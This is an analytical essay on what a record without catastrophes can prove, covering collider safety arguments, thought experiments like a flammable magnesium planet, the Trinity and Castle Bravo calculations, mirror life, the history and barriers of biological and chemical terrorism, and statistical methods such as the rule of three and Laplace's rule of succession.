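In a note added in 2015, Kent pointed out that the Moon's survival does not rule out a risk as high as the stated bounds. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, we should expect the Moon to have met one dangerous strangelet so far, which gives it a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of having met none. The risk would have to be about three times as high to make the Moon's survival less than 5 per cent likely.

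None of this makes the collider look dangerous. Kent says the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. But evidence from a safe past is about as good here as it gets, because the trials span billions of years and nobody could miss a failure. Even so, its strength varies by a factor of 500,000 between the first and third rows of the table, depending on how similar the past trials have to be to the collider's collisions.

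### Chance and design

Most technologies have no equivalent of the Moon. Ice-nine, in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, is a form of ice that stays solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. People sometimes argue that nothing like it can exist, because some would have formed by chance and frozen the oceans long ago. Nielsen thinks this is reasonable up to a point. But the number of possible arrangements of water molecules grows exponentially with the number of molecules, so billions of years of random jostling have covered only a minute fraction of them. Someone who understood water deeply would not search at random, and so might find an arrangement that chance has missed.

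As a toy example, suppose a dangerous object has 100 parts, each of which can face one of two ways, and only one arrangement works. There are about 10³⁰ arrangements. At a billion random tries a second, trying that many would take about 40 trillion years, or about 3,000 times the age of the universe. Someone who knew enough to test each part separately would need at most 200 tries.

Real materials are less random than this. Molecules tend to settle into stable arrangements, so a form of ice that was both very stable and easy to reach probably would have turned up. The argument from chance therefore counts against dangers close to what nature already does. It has little force against anything that requires a long series of specific steps, each useless without the others, as much technology does. Nielsen argues that new weapons generally come from better understanding and hardly ever from accident.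 He does not claim that ice-nine or an easy nuclear bomb is likely.

Anders Sandberg's *Don't Worry* makes a related point about nuclear fission. The title comes from a 1940 magazine article that reassured readers that chain reactions in uranium die out. The experiments behind the article were sound for the conditions physicists had tested, but engineers then deliberately changed those conditions. "The natural state is not a reliable indicator of the technical state," Sandberg writes. He thinks this kind of reassurance holds only if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result extends smoothly to new ones. The danger must also depend on the thing that cannot happen. On this last condition, he argues that even if AI systems will always make things up, it doesn't follow that they are safe, since people who hallucinate can be dangerous too.

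Human experiments are in one respect better evidence than natural events, because people try things that never happen by themselves. If a disaster needed only common materials and the chemistry of 1900, chemists and curious teenagers would have had a fair chance of stumbling on it over a century. But they mostly tried what the theories of their day made interesting, and a new theory can change which experiments seem worth trying.

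### A planet that has never seen fire

To show that a world could be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium sand. Each grain has a thin, inert coating of magnesium oxide that formed when the air still held a little oxygen. Carbon dioxide is very good at putting out fires, so nothing on the planet ever burns, and its inhabitants have no reason to think fire is possible.

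Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a very hot spark. The spark ignites the sand despite its coating. Magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so the gas feeds the fire instead of smothering it. The flames spread from grain to grain across the deserts and consume everything in their path. Starting the fire would be trivial, and the only real barrier was that nobody knew enough chemistry.

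Up to that day, the argument from past safety would have looked excellent there, because no fire had ever destroyed the world. A sceptic could have added, correctly, that nobody had seen even a small fire of that kind.

In a footnote, Nielsen says he has made only basic checks of how magnesium oxidizes and burns in carbon dioxide, and has not done the detailed calculations. He also doesn't address natural ignition. A planet like this would presumably have lightning and meteorites, so if a hot spark were enough, the sand would have burned before the planet's inhabitants evolved. The scenario needs a trigger that a chemist can easily produce but that almost never occurs naturally. The added oxygen may provide one, but the range of conditions in which the scenario works is narrower than it first appears.

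If the details can be made to work, the example proves that ordinary physics allows worlds of this kind, which easy nukes cannot do because Bostrom had to change the facts about nuclear bombs. The example doesn't show whether the Earth is such a world or how likely that is. Nielsen admits that, as a scientist, he is strongly tempted to find a real example and settle the matter. He thinks scientists should resist that temptation, which seems right, but it means direct evidence for his side will stay scarce even if he is correct.

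### Two bomb calculations

People sometimes suspect a danger in advance and have to calculate whether it is real. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn off the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, put the chance very low. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so nobody could call it impossible. The scientists went ahead with the first nuclear test, Trinity, in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

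Teller and two colleagues explained the reasoning in a report the following year. To keep burning, air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation, and they found that the losses were always greater. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. They found that nitrogen fuses even less readily than the report had assumed, so the margin of safety was wider than it had calculated.

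People often repeat that the scientists put the odds of disaster at just under three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Kent could find no basis for it in the report. When he asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and said it was far too large.

Nine years after Trinity, the laboratory got a different calculation badly wrong. Its scientists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, to yield 6 megatons, with a likely range of 4 to 8, but it yielded 15. They had assumed that one ingredient of the fuel would contribute nothing, when in fact it supplied much of the energy. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen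 and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The true yield was almost double the top of the stated range. The range covered the doubts the scientists knew they had, but the error came from something they thought they could ignore. Bostrom calls it lucky that this calculation failed rather than the one about the atmosphere.

The Castle Bravo calculation was harder than the Trinity one because it required an accurate number. The Trinity scientists needed to know only which of two quantities was larger, and the gap was wide enough that even a fairly large error would not have changed the answer. A process they had overlooked could still have changed it, and the 1946 report acknowledged this when it called for further work. Two famous cases can't show how often such calculations fail, but Castle Bravo shows that skilled people with every reason to be careful can miss something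 important.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this implies for very small risks. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The overall chance has two parts:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is. The second part is then one in a million, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of a mistake.

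A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One of the safety arguments for RHIC had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed that its safety case ignored the fact that observers can only find themselves on planets that survived.

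So extremely small figures deserve little weight on their own. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke of odds below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that its Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure. A second argument helps if it holds even when the first one fails. Ord and colleagues praise the analysis Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings for providing such backup arguments. Several theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, known physics suggests they would keep an electric charge, and any danger from charged black holes would already have shown up in those made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have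 already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They say no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also accept that their own argument may be wrong. But even if there were a 90 per cent chance that we should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10 per cent would leave a risk of about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

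The formula's weakness is that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. The example's figure of one in a thousand is only an illustration. The chance may often be tiny, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. When Max Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the flaw in the RHIC case in 2005, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original estimate. The formula is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who puts the chance of an easy route to mass destruction at one in a billion, but it doesn't provide the actual chance.

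### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about mirror organisms, a danger with no known precedent in nature. Many of the molecules that living things use could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed molecules and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought doing so was probably at least ten years away and would take major technical advances.

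They worried that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognize mirror bacteria, and that few natural predators could keep the bacteria in check. Such bacteria might then spread widely and cause lethal infections in many species. Several members of the group had hoped to create mirror cells, and some had at first doubted that the danger was serious. The group recommended that nobody make mirror organisms, or fund attempts to make them, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

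Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the warning, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. There is broad support for not building one, but researchers disagree much more about the preliminary research, because mirror versions of single molecules cannot reproduce and might make longer-lasting medicines. Some also doubt that mirror bacteria would find enough food to thrive outside a laboratory.

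Four billion years without mirror bacteria do not show that they would be safe. Evolution works through small changes, each of which the organism must survive, and no series of such changes leads from an ordinary cell to its mirror image. The Moon has survived an enormous number of cosmic-ray hits, which is evidence that similar collisions are safe, but as far as anyone knows, no mirror bacterium has ever lived, so there is no comparable evidence about them.

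The warning could be mistaken, but doubt affects a large risk differently from a tiny one. A 20 per cent chance of disaster if the scientists are right would still be a 10 per cent risk overall if there were a 50 per cent chance that they were wrong and the bacteria were harmless.

Making mirror life would take experts years of difficult work, so it is not an easy route to mass destruction. That difficulty also made a timely warning possible. Biologists recognized the danger before anyone could make mirror life, so they had years to decide not to make it. On the magnesium planet, by contrast, anyone who understood the danger could cause it the same afternoon.

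## Why there have been so few mass-casualty attacks

A few groups have tried to kill large numbers of people with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Their attempts are the best evidence about what has prevented a catastrophe, and so about whether that protection will last.

### Attacks and plots

Biological attacks are rare and usually harm nobody. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), cite a review that listed 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, about one a year. Only one killed anyone. Chemical attacks are more common. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (2025) counts 353 incidents and 44 deaths. These totals are rough. The chemical count includes seven deaths from the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, one of the most closely studied attacks on record, while other sources give 13 or 14.

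In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh infected people in an Oregon town with salmonella, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. They made 751 people ill, and nobody died.

Aum Shinrikyo had several thousand members, some with advanced training in chemistry and biology. According to Bleek in *CNS Issue Brief*, it ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any non-state group yet discovered. The cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, after failing to win influence through elections, and spent about six years and $10 million on biological weapons. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* says the cult's attempts in 1990, on targets including the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament, went unnoticed because the toxin was harmless. A release over a neighbourhood in 1993 killed some pets and birds but injured no people.

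The cult had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and hurting more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Toby Ord puts the deaths from all of Aum's chemical attacks at 22.

The only deadly case among the 42 was the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later said that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from.

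Al-Qaeda had money and a secure base in Afghanistan, and it openly wanted to kill Americans in large numbers. In a 1999 memo Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote that its enemies had drawn its attention to biological weapons by repeatedly saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda recruited a few trained biologists and set up a laboratory, but as far as anyone knows it had not produced a usable weapon when the American invasion ended the work in late 2001. The group also tried and failed to buy uranium in the 1990s, and it used hijacked airliners for its deadliest attack.

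The plots that came to light in 2026 were small by comparison. In June, Indian investigators charged three men, one of them a doctor, over an alleged plan linked to Islamic State for mass poisonings with the toxin ricin (IBTimes UK, *Bio-Terror Alert*, 2026). In Ohio, a grand jury indicted a 34-year-old man for possessing ricin (Phillips, *Ohio man charged for possessing dangerous biological weapon, ricin*, 2026). He already had a conviction for a 2012 plot to blow up a bridge (Salley, *East Cleveland man convicted in 2012 bridge-bombing plot indicted on ricin charges*, 2026). In Pennsylvania, the FBI arrested a 21-year-old accused of planning to poison food at synagogues (The Yeshiva World, *TERROR PLOT FOILED*). The 2026 cases are all accusations. Ricin can't spread from person to person, so even a successful attack with it would have caused a mass poisoning, not an epidemic.

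### Accidents

Accidents have killed more people than any of these biological or chemical attacks. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992.

The influenza outbreak of 1977 was far larger. A strain that had vanished some twenty years earlier returned and spread around the world. Influenza normally changes every year, but this strain was almost identical to samples from about 1950, so many researchers suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Estimates of the death toll run as high as about 700,000. If the suspicion and that estimate are both right, people have already caused an epidemic well above the 100,000-death threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

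An accident needs no motive, and the people who cause it already have the skill and materials. Accidents therefore give some idea of what can happen without those barriers. The anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, a city of more than a million people, killed only dozens because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. The 1977 flu strain did spread that way and reached the rest of the world. But it was a natural virus that older people had already been exposed to, so it is poor evidence of how much harm a deliberately chosen virus would do.

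### How many people want mass death

The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone wants to kill on that scale. Pinker argues that if many people were eager for senseless destruction, every city would have daily bombings and acts of sabotage. Such crimes are uncommon even though they take little skill, which is strong evidence that few people want to commit them.

Righetti estimates how common the motive is. Among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, he thinks about 0.3 in a million would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year. He puts the rate for science and engineering graduates in general at a tenth of that. Even at the higher rate, the 89,000 people he thinks could engineer a virus would make one attempt about every 37 years. These rates are judgements, because almost nobody has tried.

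Some attackers who did have the skill seem to have had smaller aims than mass killing. The Rajneeshees wanted to win an election. The FBI thought Ivins hoped to revive support for the vaccine programme he worked on.

Aum and al-Qaeda are the best evidence on the other side. Ord describes Aum as a group that wanted to destroy humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad replies that the cult expected its own followers to survive and rebuild first Japan and then the world. Thorstad is right about the cult's beliefs, but a group that wants all unbelievers dead is still dangerous, and if it used a contagious disease, it might kill its own members too. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* adds that people who think the world would be better without humans could be capable and careful enough to work in secret for years. The paper gives no figure for how many such people exist, and its claim is hard to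 check because they would leave no trace until they succeeded.

### Whether the people who want it are competent

People who want to cause mass death may also be bad at organizing it. According to Transformer, Aum's subway attack could have killed hundreds of people, potentially thousands, if the cult had carried it out as originally planned.

One general reason may be that learning advanced biology takes years of cooperation with teachers and colleagues, which probably puts off many people who would want to kill indiscriminately. But the September 11 hijackers planned carefully for a long time, and if the FBI was right about Ivins, a respected government scientist carried out the only deadly biological attack on the list. Bleek also found that repeated failure did not discourage Aum. A group that keeps trying may eventually learn, but the police broke up Aum within weeks of its worst attack.

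### Skills that instructions leave out

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, thinks the main barrier is tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people cannot fully put into words. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes how Soviet scientists in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years in all to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site then took three years of experiments.

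Some of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons belongs to individuals, who may not notice that they have it. Some exists only in a team and tends to disappear when the team splits up. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that secrecy makes learning harder, because people who must hide their work can't discuss it freely. She finds the same problems in small programmes, including Aum's, as in large ones. By her figures, the Soviet Union spent about $35 billion on biological weapons over sixty years, but its work on engineered germs never got past an exploratory stage.

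Kathleen Vogel, another scholar of biological weapons, reached a similar view by studying civilian research. She found that the American scientists who built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002 had relied on skills their laboratory had developed over many years. Many commentators had concluded from the experiment that anyone could now do the same.

Aum provides the best single test of this explanation. The cult failed with biological weapons but succeeded with chemical ones, with the same money and willingness to kill. A lack of motive can't explain the difference, and neither can policing, since the police stopped neither programme in time. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a team that interviewed former members, some of them on death row, for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). He said at the launch that a person with the right training can "follow the recipe" for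 chemical weapons, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Aum is only one group, and a cult with better biologists might have done better.

The evidence about tacit knowledge has two weaknesses. Most of it comes from states that wanted weapons they could store for years and rely on in battle. An attacker might settle for something much less reliable, and one using a contagious disease would not need a state's capacity for production and delivery. The evidence is also old. Skills that took years to pass on in the 1980s may be easier to replace now. In a laboratory troubleshooting test that the biosecurity group SecureBio ran in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told the publication Transformer that people may call such knowledge tacit only because nobody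 can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that advice from an AI model is still only written instruction. Beginners can't tell when it is wrong, and it doesn't give them hands-on skill. The trial in which 153 novices did no better with a chatbot supports her, at least for models from mid-2025. Automated laboratories that people can hire remotely, which Vogel lists among the developments that worry officials, would challenge her argument more directly because they could replace hands-on skill as well.

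Specialists also disagree about how scarce the skills are. Abi Olvera asked two of them, for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, how many Americans could misuse the genetic sequence of a virus. One put the number in universities alone at 6,000 to 10,000, and the other's final figure was 40 to 70. They disagreed about how hard one technical step is and about whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night, which depends on how well colleagues watch one another rather than on skill.

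### Materials that are hard to get

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of how controlling materials protects against attacks. Knowledge of how to design a bomb has been spreading since the 1940s. In a secret experiment from 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public sources, and they produced a credible design.

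The physicists could not have built their bomb without fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. Making it takes large industrial plants, which are expensive and hard to hide, and states guard what they have. Aum and al-Qaeda both wanted nuclear weapons, and *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) treats the cult's attempt as a serious engineering project, but neither group came close to getting one.

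Control of such material is imperfect. The International Atomic Energy Agency has recorded more than a dozen cases since 1993 in which it was outside lawful control, most involving tiny amounts. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got past the fences of a complex in Tennessee and reached the building where the United States stores its highly enriched uranium. They wanted to protest and took nothing.

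Many dangerous germs occur in nature, so biology has no close equivalent of fissile material. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that analysts who judge biological weapons by the nuclear example wrongly conclude that the weapons are easy to make because the materials are easy to get. On this account, the difficulty comes later, in handling living things. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can partly substitute for material control by refusing suspicious orders, but Transformer reported in early 2026 that no American law required them to check.

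### Police and the fear of discovery

The arrests of 2026 suggest that the police catch many plotters. In the Pennsylvania case, an undercover FBI agent had contacted the suspect. Investigators can also disrupt weapons work without catching anyone. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points to Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum, where the prospect of an inspection or a police visit could lead people to halt work, move equipment and even destroy some of their stocks. Such interruptions especially harm work with living organisms.

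Arrests are a biased sample, though. Undercover agents mostly find people who talk about their plans or look for help, and these may be the people least able to succeed. The Japanese police missed Aum's biological attacks, and the FBI took almost seven years to settle on a suspect for the anthrax letters. The police have probably been better at stopping ordinary plots than at stopping skilled people who work alone.

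### Simpler weapons

Biological weapons also suit most attackers poorly. The professionals Olvera interviewed pointed out that nobody can time or aim a virus, and that vaccinating one's own side in advance would give the plan away. Bombs, guns and chemicals are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. A woman arrested in 2026 over an alleged plot against the New York State Capitol was planning a bombing, according to CBS News' *Woman accused of plotting "major attack" on New York State Capitol building*. *From pandemics to preparedness* (2025) cites only 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, about a tenth of the number of chemical incidents over roughly the same period.

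Attackers may prefer simpler weapons only because more complex ones are so difficult to make, in which case their preference could change if the difficulty disappeared. Aum began with biological weapons and turned to chemical ones after its biological attempts failed. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible, whoever they were, would not mind that a virus is impossible to aim.

### What each explanation predicts

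All six explanations fit the same safe past, but they make different predictions about what happens when better tools arrive.

| Main reason attacks are rare | Effect of tools that replace skill | What would end the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Few people want mass death | Little | A rise in the number who do |
| Those who want it are disorganized | Some, if the tools also help with planning | More capable groups, or better planning tools |
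| Hands-on skill is scarce | The protection ends | The tools themselves |
| Materials are controlled | Little | Theft, lax controls or a substitute material |
| Police catch plotters | Some, if attackers no longer need accomplices | Plots that leave fewer signs |
| Simpler weapons serve better | Little, while mass-casualty weapons remain harder to use | A mass-casualty weapon that is as easy to use as a bomb |

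Serious attempts to cause mass death have been rare and have failed, which suggests that a lack of motive and a lack of skill both matter. Attempts would usually succeed if a lack of motive were the only barrier, and they would be common if a lack of skill were the only one.

When several barriers matter, their effects multiply. Suppose a lack of skill stops 99 of every 100 people who would otherwise carry out an attack. Removing that barrier would make attacks a hundred times as common, however few people have the motive, though the total might still be small. Better tools would therefore change little only if a lack of skill was stopping hardly anyone.

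The barriers also depend on one another. Plotters work in secret because they fear the police, and this secrecy keeps them from learning. A tool that could replace expert colleagues would weaken both barriers, because one person could then learn in secret.

The nuclear record is good evidence that terrorists will remain very unlikely to get a bomb as long as states control fissile material, no matter how widely design knowledge spreads. It provides little evidence about biological weapons, where attackers are probably held back more by a lack of skill than by a lack of materials.

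### Thorstad and his critics

Thorstad makes the sceptical case in his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*. He mainly disputes Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Thorstad finds that sceptics accept almost all of Ord's evidence. Laboratories have had leaks, biotechnology is getting cheaper, and the Soviet Union employed 9,000 scientists on biological weapons, but none of this shows that anyone could make a germ capable of ending civilization. Ord also leaves out how far the Soviet programme fell short. One expert whom Thorstad quotes concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a single battle.

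Thorstad also cites a study by Catherine Jefferson and colleagues, who think a real biological attack would probably be crude and kill far fewer people than the usual scenarios suggest. He argues that Ord should have to provide detailed evidence for such a large claim. In *Possible Is Not Plausible*, the weapons specialists Arnold and Mauroni (2026) make a similar but broader complaint about the influence of nightmare scenarios on policy.

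The researcher Steven Byrnes answers that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it is today. Nobody can observe it yet. For the same reason, a Soviet failure in the 1980s is weak evidence about what a programme could do a century later. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Thorstad's article, replies that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, and that trends such as the rate of laboratory accidents could provide some evidence. Both points are fair, but Byrnes's bears more directly on the argument from past safety, because the Soviet record predicts the future only if the same difficulties persist.

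Other critics question Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical. One reader checked the sources in an earlier part of the series and found two papers, with seven authors in total, and a panel of four. Another pointed to the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which the specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from an engineered germ by 2100 was 1 per cent. That is lower than Ord's figure for a broader kind of catastrophe, but it suggests that the specialists did not dismiss the risk. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, to which Ord belongs, so they may not be typical either. Thorstad called his claim uncontroversial and did not supply a larger survey.

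Thorstad argues persuasively that Ord's published reasons do not support an estimate of 1 in 30. But that does not show that a low estimate is right, and Thorstad does not offer a figure of his own. He is also arguing about the end of civilization, a far higher threshold than a million deaths. He notes that an American government report of about a thousand pages on risky virus research never mentions a threat to humanity's survival. The largest death toll it models is 80 million.

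## What a record with no catastrophes proves

Nobody outside a government has ever set off a nuclear explosion. By 2026, that record covers 81 years, counting from the first bomb in 1945. Statisticians have several ways to estimate a yearly risk from such a record, and here the results range from about 0.1 to nearly 4 per cent. Most of the difference comes from what people assume before they look at the record.

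### The rule of three

If the risk each year is p, the chance of one clean year is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule of three finds the risk at which a clean record would have been only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 81 years, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is 3/81, or 3.7 per cent a year. If the true risk were higher, the chance of 81 years without a catastrophe would be less than one in twenty.

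Doctors use the rule too. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a disaster. After 60 such operations, a surgeon can claim only that the risk of disaster is probably below 5 per cent.

People sometimes apply a bound to a much longer period than the one it describes. At 3.7 per cent a year, a nuclear explosion by a non-state group would be 95 per cent likely within the next 81 years, so the bound does not rule out a future much worse than the past. Kent found this mistake in the second team's paper on the RHIC collider. The team thought its bound of 2 in 100 million for a ten-year run meant that the machine could safely run for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as the bound allows, 50 million such runs would have a 63 per cent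 chance of destroying the Earth.

A high bound is not always the cautious choice, either. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), Winkler, Smith and Fryback describe how Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 0.023 per cent. Using that figure to be on the safe side gave her a 1.8 per cent chance of having the disorder. The statisticians' best estimate of the false-alarm rate was lower, which put her chance at 5.3 per cent, about three times as high.

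### Laplace's rule of succession

To get an estimate instead of a bound, a statistician needs a prior, meaning a view of how likely each level of risk was before anyone saw the record. The oldest recipe comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902). He supposed that an unknown probability could equally well have any value between zero and one, which statisticians now call a uniform prior. Bayesian updating then shifts weight towards the values that fit the record best, and the weighted average is the estimate. After n years without an event:

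chance of an event next year = 1/(n + 2)

For 81 years this gives 1/83, or 1.2 per cent. After n clean years, the chance of m more is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m), so a record of 81 clean years has about an even chance of lasting another 81. More generally, something that has lasted X years has roughly an even chance of lasting another X.

This answer depends heavily on the uniform prior, which puts half its weight on yearly risks above 50 per cent and nine-tenths on risks above 10 per cent. Someone who held that prior in 1945 would have put the chance of a non-state nuclear explosion within the first year at 50 per cent, and the chance of 81 years without one at 1 in 82. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the same reasoning gives a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first full year in which two countries had the bomb. It argues that the rule nearly always overestimates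 the chance of unprecedented events because it ignores what people knew at the start.

The article's remedy is to use comparable events to choose a plausible risk for the first year, say 1 in M. After N years without a catastrophe, the estimate is about 1 in (M + N). The table shows how much this choice affects the estimate for the nuclear record. The Jeffreys prior, in the second row, is another common "neutral" choice, which puts most of its weight near zero and one.

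| Starting assumption in 1945 | Risk in the first year | Estimate after 81 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's uniform prior | 50% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys prior | 50% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 50 | 2% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.09% |

The 81 years greatly lower an estimate that started from Laplace's prior but barely change one that started at 1 in 1,000. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is neutral when the event has never happened, and that people should use whatever relevant knowledge they have. In their example, a new dye for X-ray scans had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, so the rule of three put the upper bound on the risk at 1.8 per cent. But doctors knew that the old dye caused such reactions in 0.15 per cent of patients, and a prior based on that figure lowered the upper bound to 0.11 per cent. Nuclear terrorism has no similar event with a known rate, so forecasters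 disagree about what to base a prior on.

The forecast from Laplace's rule also depends on how finely people divide up time, as Sevilla and Erdil (2022) show in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. For the nuclear record, treating all 81 years as one trial gives a two-in-three chance that the next 81 will be clean, while treating each year as a trial gives about one in two. Their version of the rule gives one in two however the time is divided. They warn that it is still a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait before the first event.

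### Which risks the record can tell apart

Comparing specific levels of risk avoids some of these arguments, because anyone can calculate how likely a past without catastrophes would have been at each level, whatever they believed beforehand.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 clean years | Chance of an event in the next 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% (1 in 5,000) | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 44% | 56% |
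| 0.1% | 92% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.8% |

Eighty-one years without a catastrophe all but rule out a constant risk of 10 per cent a year. But such a record is only 2.2 times as likely at a constant risk of 0.01 per cent a year as at 1 per cent, a risk a hundred times larger.

Someone who began by thinking these two figures equally likely should, given the record, be 69 per cent confident in the lower one. Their overall estimate of the risk would still be about 0.3 per cent a year, nearly all of it from the remaining 31 per cent chance that the higher figure is right. They would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Distinguishing 0.1 per cent from 0.01 per cent with the same confidence would take more than 3,000 such years.

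### When a weapon becomes cheaper

These calculations assume that the risk is constant, that past years resemble future ones, and that the event could have happened in every year counted. A fall in the cost of a weapon can undermine all three.

Suppose the yearly risk has doubled every ten years and has now reached 1 per cent. The chance of getting through the past 81 years without an event would have been about 86 per cent, so the clean record would be no surprise. But if the doubling continued, the chance of an event within the next thirty years would be about two in three. Laplace's rule gives 27 per cent for the same period. The record can't show which forecast is better, because most of the risk in the first one is in future years.

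The statistician Gentry White gives a real example in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013). In 1864 no American president had been assassinated, so anyone forecasting from the record alone would have expected no assassinations in the next forty years. Assassins killed three presidents between 1865 and 1901. The rule of three, applied to the 75 years without an assassination since 1789, would have given an upper bound of 4 per cent a year, but the actual rate from 1865 to 1901 was about 8 per cent. By White's reckoning, forecasters who then relied on the recent past would have expected about five assassinations in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

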